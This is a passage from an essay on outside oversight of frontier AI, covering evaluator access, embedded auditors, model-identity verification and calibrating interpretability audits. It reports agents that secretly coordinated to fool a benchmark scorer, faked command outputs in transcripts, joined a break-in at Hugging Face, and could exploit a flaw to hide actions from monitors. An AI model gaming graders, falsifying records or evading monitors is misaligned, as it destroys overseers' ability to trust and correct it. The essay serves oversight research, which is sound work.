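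That objection is strongest against laws that require only a report. Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports and audits, but he can't yet see what would make either enforceable. Four changes might help, though each has a weakness.

A law could fix the thresholds for action in advance. SB 53 requires companies to describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the companies choose them and can change them. A threshold for internals, such as "no release if the probe scores above 0.5", would reward a company for training against the probe or picking a weak one. Fixing the procedure would be safer. Before testing, the company would register its tools, their settings and what counts as an alarm. Afterwards, it would report how many versions it had tested. If a model set off an alarm, the company could not release it until an outsider had accepted the company's explanation.

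A power to block releases would give that rule force, provided the agency could finish its tests on time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework built around mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, before a model is released. CAISI could not block a model, and the company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would approve models by default. If a missed deadline stopped the release instead, the agency's delays would cost companies money, and they would have a reason to lobby for it to be better funded.

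Liability would affect the company's own calculation. In the earlier example, a release had a 5% chance of a disaster that would cost the company $2 billion and everyone else $48 billion. Amodei wants companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law. If *p* is the chance that courts would find the company at fault and award full damages, then

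expected cost of releasing = 5% × ($2 billion + *p* × $48 billion)

This exceeds the $500 million cost of waiting once *p* is above one in six. The threat of lawsuits could therefore persuade a company to wait even if victims usually lost. But it would also raise the cost of ignoring an alarm, which gives the company another reason not to inspect. Liability for harm probably needs to be combined with a duty to inspect. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability, but neither thinks it is enough on its own.

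Whistleblower protection could expose inspection findings that companies conceal. California and Illinois protect employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. In California, once such an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with directors every quarter, which would make alarming findings harder to conceal. New York's act has no equivalent provisions.

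The protection is still narrow. An interpretability researcher doing basic science might not count as responsible for risk. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the information reveals a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law, which a single ambiguous reading may not provide. The two acts protect disclosures to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR, which is at the centre of Korbak's dispute with OpenAI. Legislators could extend the protection to disclosures made to approved evaluators, who would be able to judge what a reading means.

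## What access would outside parties need, and who has it now?

A warning from inside a company is of little use to an outside evaluator who can't check it. An evaluator who can only send prompts to the model can look for the behaviour the warning describes, but can't repeat the inspection of the model's internals that prompted it. Outside the EU, evaluators mostly see only what the company chooses to show them.

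### What each level of access can establish

Black-box access has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, and that auditors can easily repeat a query. But nobody can test every input, and Casper and colleagues note that black-box testers can't separate a model from the filters around it. If a dangerous request fails, the model may have refused it or a filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone steals the weights, because the thief could run the model without the filters, leaving only its own refusals as a safeguard.

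The next step up, often called grey-box access, lets an auditor see some of the model's numbers, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries. An auditor who samples 500 answers has a 61% chance of never seeing it (0.999⁵⁰⁰). With access to the probabilities, the auditor can calculate the one-in-1,000 figure directly by multiplying together the probabilities of each token in that answer.

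With activations, an auditor can train probes to find information that the model holds but that doesn't appear in its answers. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' political views. A black-box tester can only compare the answers it gives to people who call themselves liberal or conservative. A tester with activations can train a classifier to work out which label the user gave. If no classifier can do this, the model probably hasn't kept the information and so can't act on it. That would be rare positive evidence that a fault is absent. However, a capable model will usually keep the information, and then the test can't show whether the model flatters its users.

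Gradients help auditors find inputs that make a model fail. A gradient is a list showing how much a chosen output would change if each input number changed slightly. An auditor who can only query the model needs about 10,001 queries to estimate the gradient for a 10,000-pixel image, one for the original and one for each altered pixel. An auditor with the weights can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the model. Casper and colleagues report that attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using gradients to search for them on an open model, then trying them on the closed ones.

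Text is harder to adjust than images, because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. Auditors can instead use gradients to alter the model's activations in ways that make bad behaviour more likely. If the model still behaves safely, it has passed a harder test than a list of prompts. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no real prompt that produces those activations.

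Auditors who can change a model's weights can retrain it to bring out abilities it normally hides or refuses to use. Retraining also shows what a thief could do with the weights. Researchers have almost entirely undone models' safety training by retraining them on a small number of harmful examples.

None of this shows where a fault came from or whether the company knew about it. Auditors need training data, internal test results and conversations with staff to find that out. These can be more useful than the weights. In Anthropic's auditing game, AI agents that could search the planted documents often found the fake study almost at once.

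In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) combine access to the model and information about it into three levels. The lowest, black-box access with minimal information, might be enough for a minor update. The middle level adds some internal numbers and substantial information. The highest, white-box access with comprehensive information, suits models far more capable than their predecessors, or cases where the release decision depends on the result. Charnock and colleagues think these levels match the terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative" in the EU's code, which doesn't define what access is appropriate.

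They also count time as part of access. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. An outsider with a week of black-box access could have repeated Anthropic's blackmail test on that model, but could not have repeated the edit to its activations that changed the result.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work permanently on their premises. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, quoted in The Indian Express, he says these evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. They would report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. They would have desks, badges and company laptops, with permissions mostly comparable to those of the company's own risk assessors.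 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon pledged to do the same.

Anthropic's first choice was Accenture, a consulting firm. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture does, so outsiders would have less reason to believe a favourable report from it, even if its work is honest.

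By mid-October Anthropic had also given access to METR, a nonprofit. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six researchers have laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. This access is close to what Amodei promised, but it's unclear whether METR can run its own interpretability experiments, since a company's risk assessors may not run any either.

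Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. That seems right if an audit means reviewing everything, but six people can still investigate a few serious questions, as long as they choose the questions themselves.

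OpenAI's version, which it announced in November, is more limited. It signed agreements with four organisations for a first set of assessments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors will get some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including model checkpoints (saved versions from during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each has its own subject:

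- Apollo Research has a team of six for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a small independent evaluator, has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training.

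Only Goodfire has the stated task of reading internals, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. It will publish some of them, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire has the clearest view of the internals of any outsider. Its work is useful, but a regulator couldn't treat it as an audit, because Goodfire sells interpretability and is there mainly to help OpenAI fix its models.

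Mowshowitz is glad the pilots are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but he complains that the access is "nothing like employee level". The pilots are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of Amodei's proposal. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. He says nobody had a good answer when he asked colleagues why they were having those conversations at all.

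Even limited access has let outsiders find flaws they couldn't have found through a chat window. METR (2026) reported in March that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring. He found several new vulnerabilities, though none that severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's sabotage report. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar exercise at OpenAI that summer. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI says it has fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

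Evaluators have found weaknesses in companies' arguments as well as their software. In May, METR (2026) concluded that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, a problem that reading the model's activations would not have exposed. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

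### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

METR's investigation of OpenAI's July incident shows how much outsiders can learn from records alone. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt describe six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI in advance, including one the company requested. They received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with unedited written reasoning. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

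The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that required them to break into software through a specified vulnerability. Many of the tasks were impossible. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to communicate through a shared software repository and began collaborating on ways to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

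The agents had also tampered with the evidence. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had solved each task, so they looked for ways to falsify them. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked command outputs. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed better ones.

Extra time and more transcripts changed the investigators' findings. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out what was missing, the company invited them back and gave them a much larger set. They then traced a random sample of 100 messages to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board.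 Until the third visit, they also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, meant a stage of a project, when it was actually the name of an agent.

The biggest gap in the investigators' access was that they could not query the unreleased research model that ran about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the investigators from replaying a decision with one detail changed, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or reading the model's activations behind that decision. They had to infer why the agents acted as they did from what the agents wrote.

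They also had far too much text to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the attackers, and spent roughly $400,000 of free computing credits on it. The Sol agents wrote over a thousand pages of analysis and made errors that went unnoticed for some time. For example, one attacker used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the Sol agent that summarised the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second Sol agent, asked to check, suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because the other attackers had approved the action.

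Under the agreement, the investigators were not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned fixes would work. Six days were enough to establish what the agents did, and probably why, but not to tell the public whether it would happen again. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace such incidents to particular training runs, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

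### The UK institute loses access, then regains it

Government testers also depend on developers' permission. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026 without letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out. The institute's director said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to the model.

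Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their newest models with the institute until US authorities had tested them. A senior American official defended the request, saying "they're American companies". The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the restriction wasn't complete.

It also didn't last. According to The Indian Express, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told reporters in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he didn't name the others. The institute then tested Mythos 5.2 before its launch in November. Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

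The episode matters because the institute found the universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, and its test in July led Mythos 5 to attack a real developer. A company or government that can exclude such a tester can also choose which release the tester doesn't see. If that release is the model with the worst fault, the public may not learn of the fault until someone encounters it in use.

### Theft, trade secrets and national security

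Companies have serious reasons to limit access. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, after which nobody could recall the model. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, by attacksurfaceai, describes a reported breach in April 2026 in which an unauthorised group used Mythos Preview through access meant for one of Anthropic's contractors.

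The most detailed study of these risks comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from AI companies, and rates how much each kind of access would help someone steal a model, tamper with it or misuse it. It concludes that third-party access doesn't call for a blanket restriction, even though Google's support for the project might be expected to bias it towards secrecy.

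Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of each type of access. Permission to read a model's internals carries a high risk of theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change them is the most dangerous overall, because an attacker could remove safety features or plant a backdoor. Ordinary queries are among the least risky, though someone can still use the answers to train a copy. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

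Even activations can reveal weights. Suppose a neuron multiplies two inputs by secret weights and adds the results. If inputs of 1 and 0 give 3, the first weight is 3. If inputs of 1 and 1 then give 5, the second is 2. A real neuron might have 10,000 inputs, but 10,000 sufficiently different and exact readings of a layer's inputs and outputs would in principle reveal all its weights. One long transcript could supply that many. Casper and colleagues therefore warn that withholding the weights doesn't by itself make access safe. They also say that sharing a small part of the weights may do little harm.

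One remedy is for the auditor to send code to the company's servers, where it reads the activations and returns only the result, such as a probe's score. Casper and colleagues call this de facto white-box access if the auditor can run any analysis without copying the weights. They also describe a version in which auditors develop tests on a mock model they can examine completely, then submit those tests to run on the real one. Nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible and secure enough for every audit.

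Secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer's hardware, could keep the auditor's test and the company's model secret from each other. Charnock and colleagues think such tools still need to become more efficient on large computations, and current enclaves require all the parties to be online at once. (An auditor working remotely would also need proof that the server was running the right model.)

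The simplest remedy is to have auditors work on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear sites in person, with more than 300 inspectors. At OpenAI, the METR and Redwood researchers who tested the monitoring system had escorts and used company devices that never left the site. CNA reports that companies still worry about evaluators taking what they learn to rivals. Employees pose the same risk, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. A confidentiality agreement and a ban on quick moves to a competitor would deal with much of that risk.

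These security concerns justify tight control over weights and over permission to change them. They are a much weaker reason to keep embedded evaluators from talking to staff or choosing their own questions. Mowshowitz suggests that the reason for those limits is more ordinary, since even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide, and protecting it makes real access expensive and annoying.

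The national security argument is harder to assess from outside. A government might reasonably want to be the first to know whether a new model can break into government systems. But RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes a state's claim to see a model first from access by independent evaluators, whose purpose is assurance. A government that treats both as the same security question may shut out evaluators who could have worked safely on the company's premises.

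### Who pays, and who may publish

Most evaluators are small nonprofits that depend on invitations from very rich companies. "The problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). METR takes no payment from companies for assessments like its Hugging Face investigation, although it accepts free computing credits. But evaluators who refuse payment still need to be invited. Wijk and colleagues say they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. A regulator with a legal right of entry wouldn't face this pressure because it wouldn't need an invitation.

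Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. After the dismissals at OpenAI, Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes his account of the dismissals. If this fear is common, even an evaluator with a company badge and laptop may hear very little from employees.

The terms for publishing vary widely, even within one company:

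| Assessment | What the evaluators can publish |
|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | A broad summary of a 61-page report. OpenAI can redact sensitive information, and the evaluators can't independently disclose the redactions |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face break-in | A full report, from which OpenAI can remove anything non-public. The evaluators can say whether the redactions matter to their conclusions |
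| METR inside Anthropic | Its own assessments. Anthropic can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR can say whether it thinks they are justified |
| SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit, at Anthropic | Results of narrow reviews, with Anthropic's permission |
| Apollo inside OpenAI | Two reports. To use what employees say, Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or its own independent evidence |
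| Transluce inside OpenAI | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the best of these for the public, because a reader can learn that something is missing and whether METR objects. The exception for model architecture could still matter a great deal to interpretability, because a finding about what a particular layer does may be hard to explain without describing the layer. Anthropic could therefore have a legitimate reason to remove evidence that a technical reader needs. Apollo's terms have a similar weak point, since employees may know things that aren't written down. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm what employees say, Apollo can report the refusal.

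Transluce's limit is the most worrying because OpenAI's internal models may be more capable than the models the company sells, and one of them ran most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

Governments can restrict publication as well. US officials have reportedly told CAISI, the American testing centre, to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI has found serious problems before. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI's experts combined two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which they had first thought unexploitable, into an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI could fix those flaws without anyone publishing them. But if CAISI tests models first and publishes nothing, the public will have to trust both the company and the government.

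## How could outsiders check that what they are shown is true?

Suppose an auditor inspects a company's model and sees no sign of a problem in its activations. This result is evidence about the model the public uses only if the company serves the public that same model, the auditor saw the model's real activations, the inspection tool works on that model, and the next update doesn't undo the result. Outsiders can already check some of these conditions fairly well, but they can hardly check others at all.

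### Is the inspected model the one in use?

Even professional testers can't always tell which model they are testing. Claude Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, and classifiers screened every prompt before it reached the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's system refused flagged prompts or sent them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5. This was a safeguard, but a company could also send ordinary prompts to a weaker model to save money.

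The easiest check uses a cryptographic hash, a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same string. If the auditor hashes the weights during the inspection, anyone who later has the file can confirm that it is the one the auditor inspected. But customers of a closed model never get the file, so they couldn't use the hash to tell if the company published the hash of the model that passed and ran a different one.

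Outsiders without the file can compare behaviour instead. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a tester asks a trusted copy of the model short questions many times and records how often it gives each one-token answer. The tester then asks the public service the same questions and measures how much the frequencies differ. If the trusted copy picks 7 in 60% of tries when asked for a random number, and the service picks it in 20%, they are probably different models. However, *CertClaim* (2026) warns that tests which compare outputs with a single reference setup can flag an honest change in deployment as a substitution. Such tests would probably also miss a copy that behaves differently only when a rare phrase appears.

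Hardware attestation uses a secure enclave, the protected area of a computer's hardware mentioned earlier, to tie the hash to a running machine. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the steps. When the enclave starts, the processor hashes the code, the weights, the prompt template and the settings. It adds the time and a number used only once, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. It then signs everything with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. An outside verifier then compares the signed values with a public list of approved ones.

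*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses attestation to link an audit to later conversations. The company loads its encrypted model into an enclave, and the auditor loads encrypted tests. The enclave's software runs the tests and publishes a signed result that includes the hashes of the model and the tests. When customers later use the service, another enclave accepts only a model with the audited hash, and each reply comes with a signed record that ties it to the audit result.

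Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, at under 2 tokens a second, compared with about 200 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). They expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. Everyone would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that attestation relies on the manufacturer's keys and firmware, and on the chip not leaking secrets through signals such as timing. Attestation also covers only what happens in the enclave, so a company could serve the audited model there and use a different one for its own research.

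A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip maker. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which works much like a hash, and attaches to each reply a proof that those weights produced it. To make the proof, a program rewrites the model's calculation as a huge set of equations and commits to the intermediate values. It then answers random challenges that it would almost certainly fail if the values did not satisfy the equations. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights.

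Anthropic released a system of this kind, FlashProve, in November 2026 and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter open model from Meta. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 20 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Making the proof takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports an overhead of 41 to 50 times on a 32-billion-parameter open model, or 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request.

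Proving all of a popular service's traffic would therefore multiply its computing bill many times, but an audit needs far fewer proofs. At Solberg's price, proving 1,000 requests would cost $64. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, though, and about 19,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights, so for now Sable suits open models.

Another difficulty is that both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Commercial models use floating-point arithmetic, in which rounding can depend on details such as how the server groups its requests. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that when researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's top choices, none matched at every token. Solberg cites a disagreement rate of 6.8% of tokens for FlashProve on one set of texts. At that rate, if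 disagreements were independent, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match throughout.

Unless a company serves the whole-number version of its model to everyone, FlashProve's proof describes a model that customers don't use. By default, FlashProve also checks that each token is the model's top choice, whereas commercial models usually pick among likely tokens at random. An optional policy accepts other tokens, but a reply that passes it is weaker evidence of which model wrote it. The system handles only 1,024 tokens at a time, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes. Anthropic suggests that outside evaluators could use such proofs to confirm that the model they test is the one on sale, but it hasn't announced any use of FlashProve in its commercial services.

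Song's system accepts ordinary arithmetic. It allows for small rounding differences and checks random pieces of the calculation instead of all of it, so its guarantee is looser. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work on every reply, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that limit to 10% makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, spoil much more than half of the calculation. The guarantee is therefore probably good enough for a customer who wants the model they paid for, but not for a safety auditor, because replacing a few tokens can turn a refusal into dangerous instructions.

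Verifying a model's identity does not show that the model is safe. A company could honestly prove that it serves a particular model even if that model is dangerous.

### Did the reading come from that model?

An auditor who receives a finished reading of a model's internals has to trust whoever made it. The company might have used an older version of the model or a different prompt. The simplest defence needs no cryptography beyond a hash, which the company uses to commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the prompts and runs its own tool. Otherwise, the company could learn the prompts in advance and train the model to look safe on them. But the activations still come from software on the company's servers, so a determined company could supply false ones.

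Researchers have built ways to authenticate activations, though mostly to check replies or training. In *NanoZK* (2026), the provider publishes a hash of the activations after each layer and a separate proof that the layer's output follows from its input. Computing a probe's score takes only one multiplication and one addition for each number in the activation, so proving the score as well should require little extra computation.

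Spot-checking takes less computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the provider records the activations between blocks of layers and sends their hashes to the client. The client picks some blocks, and an enclave repeats those parts of the calculation to see whether the results match. If 5% of the recorded blocks were false, repeating 60 at random would have a 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, chance of catching at least one. If the provider had falsified only one crucial block out of 10,000, the chance of catching it would be 0.6%. Auditors should therefore repeat every calculation that their conclusions depend on and spot-check only the rest.

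Checking a sample of a run can be much faster than proving the whole run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to a complete record of one run took 5.8 milliseconds, and that opening a sampled part took even less. An older system needed 388 seconds to prove a full run of Llama 2 7B in zero knowledge.

Auditors may also want proof of a result across a whole test. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a company can prove that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) lists a proving time of 131 seconds for a 512-token test of a 13-billion-parameter model, not counting operations that the proof leaves out. Checking the proof takes under half a second. Across the models tested, a 104-fold increase in size raised the proving time only 8.3-fold. In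 principle, a company could prove a probe's average score in the same way.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) would be more expensive to authenticate, because the company would also have to prove that it correctly ran the second model, which writes the descriptions. Describing 50 activations at about 500 tokens each takes about 25,000 tokens, which would cost about 40 cents to prove at Solberg's price, and more for a model larger than the one Solberg tested. For an audit of a few thousand transcripts, cost matters less than two other problems: nobody has built such a system for a commercial model's internals, and a description proven to come from the NLA can still be wrong.

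### Do different auditors get the same answer?

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts using the same tool on the same model would file the same explanation under the EU's AI Act. The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The tool searches for a circuit, the set of connections responsible for the answer.

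Mahale ran the tool with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published work, and 7,561 of them produced an explanation. Two randomly chosen explanations differed 73% of the time. About 48% of the explanations placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and 44% in the late ones. Some of these differences were only in circuit size. But when Mahale dropped size from the explanations and compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still gave different locations for the behaviour.

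The study covered one small model and one task, and Mahale makes no claim about larger models. Still, the result suggests that two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions from genuine activations. Fixing the settings in advance would prevent a company from choosing the ones that make its model look best, but it wouldn't show that the chosen settings were right. Auditors would need a test with a known answer to check that.

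### Blind calibration

In blind calibration, a third party plants flaws in copies of the model and counts how many the inspectors find. It works like the auditing games described earlier, but it uses the model under inspection and enough copies to estimate an error rate. Some copies must have no planted flaw so that the third party can also count false alarms.

The sound copies need some harmless retraining too, because if they were identical to the original, inspectors could pick out the flawed ones by comparing weights. The third party should publish a hash of the answer list before the inspection starts, so that everyone can confirm afterwards that nobody changed the list. The inspectors should also have to commit to their settings and alarm threshold in advance.

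Suppose that the third party plants 20 flaws and the inspectors find them all. That sounds excellent, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. If the true miss rate is *m*, the chance of finding all *n* flaws is

(1 − *m*)ⁿ

If the miss rate is 14%, the chance of finding all 20 flaws is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score on 20 flaws can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 14%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 flaws with none missed, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is also about 5%. A single miss raises the limit considerably.

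| Planted flaws | Missed | Highest miss rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 22% |
| 60 | 0 | 5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |

In the earlier example, 10% of models had a hidden aim and the tool raised false alarms on 1% of sound models. If the tool missed 14% of the models with a hidden aim, a clean report would lower the chance of a hidden aim from 10% to about 1.5%. If it missed only 1% of them, the chance would fall to about 0.1%.

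The calculation assumes that each flaw is an independent trial, and a careless organiser could easily violate that assumption. If 300 flaws come from 10 training recipes, 30 from each, and the tool always finds all or none of a recipe's flaws, then finding all 300 counts as only 10 successes. The tool might still miss the flaws from as many as 26% of recipes.

The calculation also assumes that planted flaws resemble natural ones, which is much harder to check. If 20% of natural flaws take a form that the tool can't detect and nobody thinks to plant, and the tool misses only 1% of the others, its overall miss rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 21%. Planting thousands more flaws of the familiar kind would not reduce that figure. Organisers could narrow the gap between planted and natural flaws by rewarding bad behaviour during training instead of feeding the model documents that describe it,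 by having several independent groups design the flaws, and by including models that have really misbehaved, but none of these steps would show that the gap had closed.

Calibrating a frontier model would also be expensive and somewhat dangerous. The third party would need permission to change the weights, the riskiest kind of access, and would then have to guard hundreds of deliberately flawed copies. The company could instead do the training itself, on the third party's instructions. *Trusting What You Cannot See* covers training as well as ordinary use, so the third party could check that the company had followed those instructions. But the staff who trained the copies would know which flaws each one had, so they would have to stay away from the inspectors.

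I expect regulators to settle for fewer than 300 flaws, which is reasonable if they state the upper limit on the miss rate that the smaller number supports. A company that reports "20 out of 20" should also have to report "a miss rate of up to 14%".

### After the next update

Any retraining changes the hash, so an outsider with a current hash can tell that the company has changed the model. The hash doesn't show whether the change matters, because correcting the model's spelling and giving it a new hidden aim would both change the hash.

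When a company updates a model, it could prove that it trained on the data it had committed to, but auditors would still have to find out what the training did to the model. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on and leaves the main weights unchanged, takes about two to four minutes for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters. That is roughly 1,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving an update of 1,000 steps would take 34 to 69 hours if the steps were proved one after another.

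Compression raises the same problem without any new training. In Schnabl and colleagues' system, an enclave can compress the model and publish a signed link between the hashes of the original and the copy. The link shows that the copy came from the original, but not that it behaves the same way. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. An alarm threshold that suited the original might be wrong for the copy, so auditors should calibrate their tools on the version that customers use.

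A service can also change while its weights stay the same. The operator might rewrite the hidden instructions, reduce how much the model reasons or switch off a filter. Song's commitment covers the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens as well as the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unsolved problem how to check that safeguards such as output filters are in use after release.

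A full calibration after every small update would be impractical. It might be sensible to repeat the authenticated readings after each update, and the calibration whenever the company changes its training methods or the readings shift noticeably. A company could still introduce a harmful change through a series of small updates, so the approval should also expire after a fixed period.

### Eight requirements for mechanistic auditing

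Mechanistic auditing means judging a system by the internal mechanisms that produce its behaviour. *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, sets eight requirements for it. They fall under four tasks:

- Experts in the field where the model will work define the safety properties it must have.
- Technical auditors locate the circuits responsible for those properties and validate them.
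- Someone translates the explanation into the field's own terms, with an estimate of its coverage, meaning how much of the behaviour it accounts for.
- If the developer corrects a fault, auditors verify that the correction lasts and check for side effects.

A hospital might require that a diagnostic model never let a patient's insurance affect its advice. Doctors would define what counts as an effect. Auditors would look for circuits that carry insurance information into the advice and test them by changing their activations. They would tell the doctors what they found and how much it explains, such as 70% of the cases where insurance changed the advice. After the model was retrained, they would check that the effect was gone, that it didn't return, and that the patient's postcode hadn't started to affect the advice instead.

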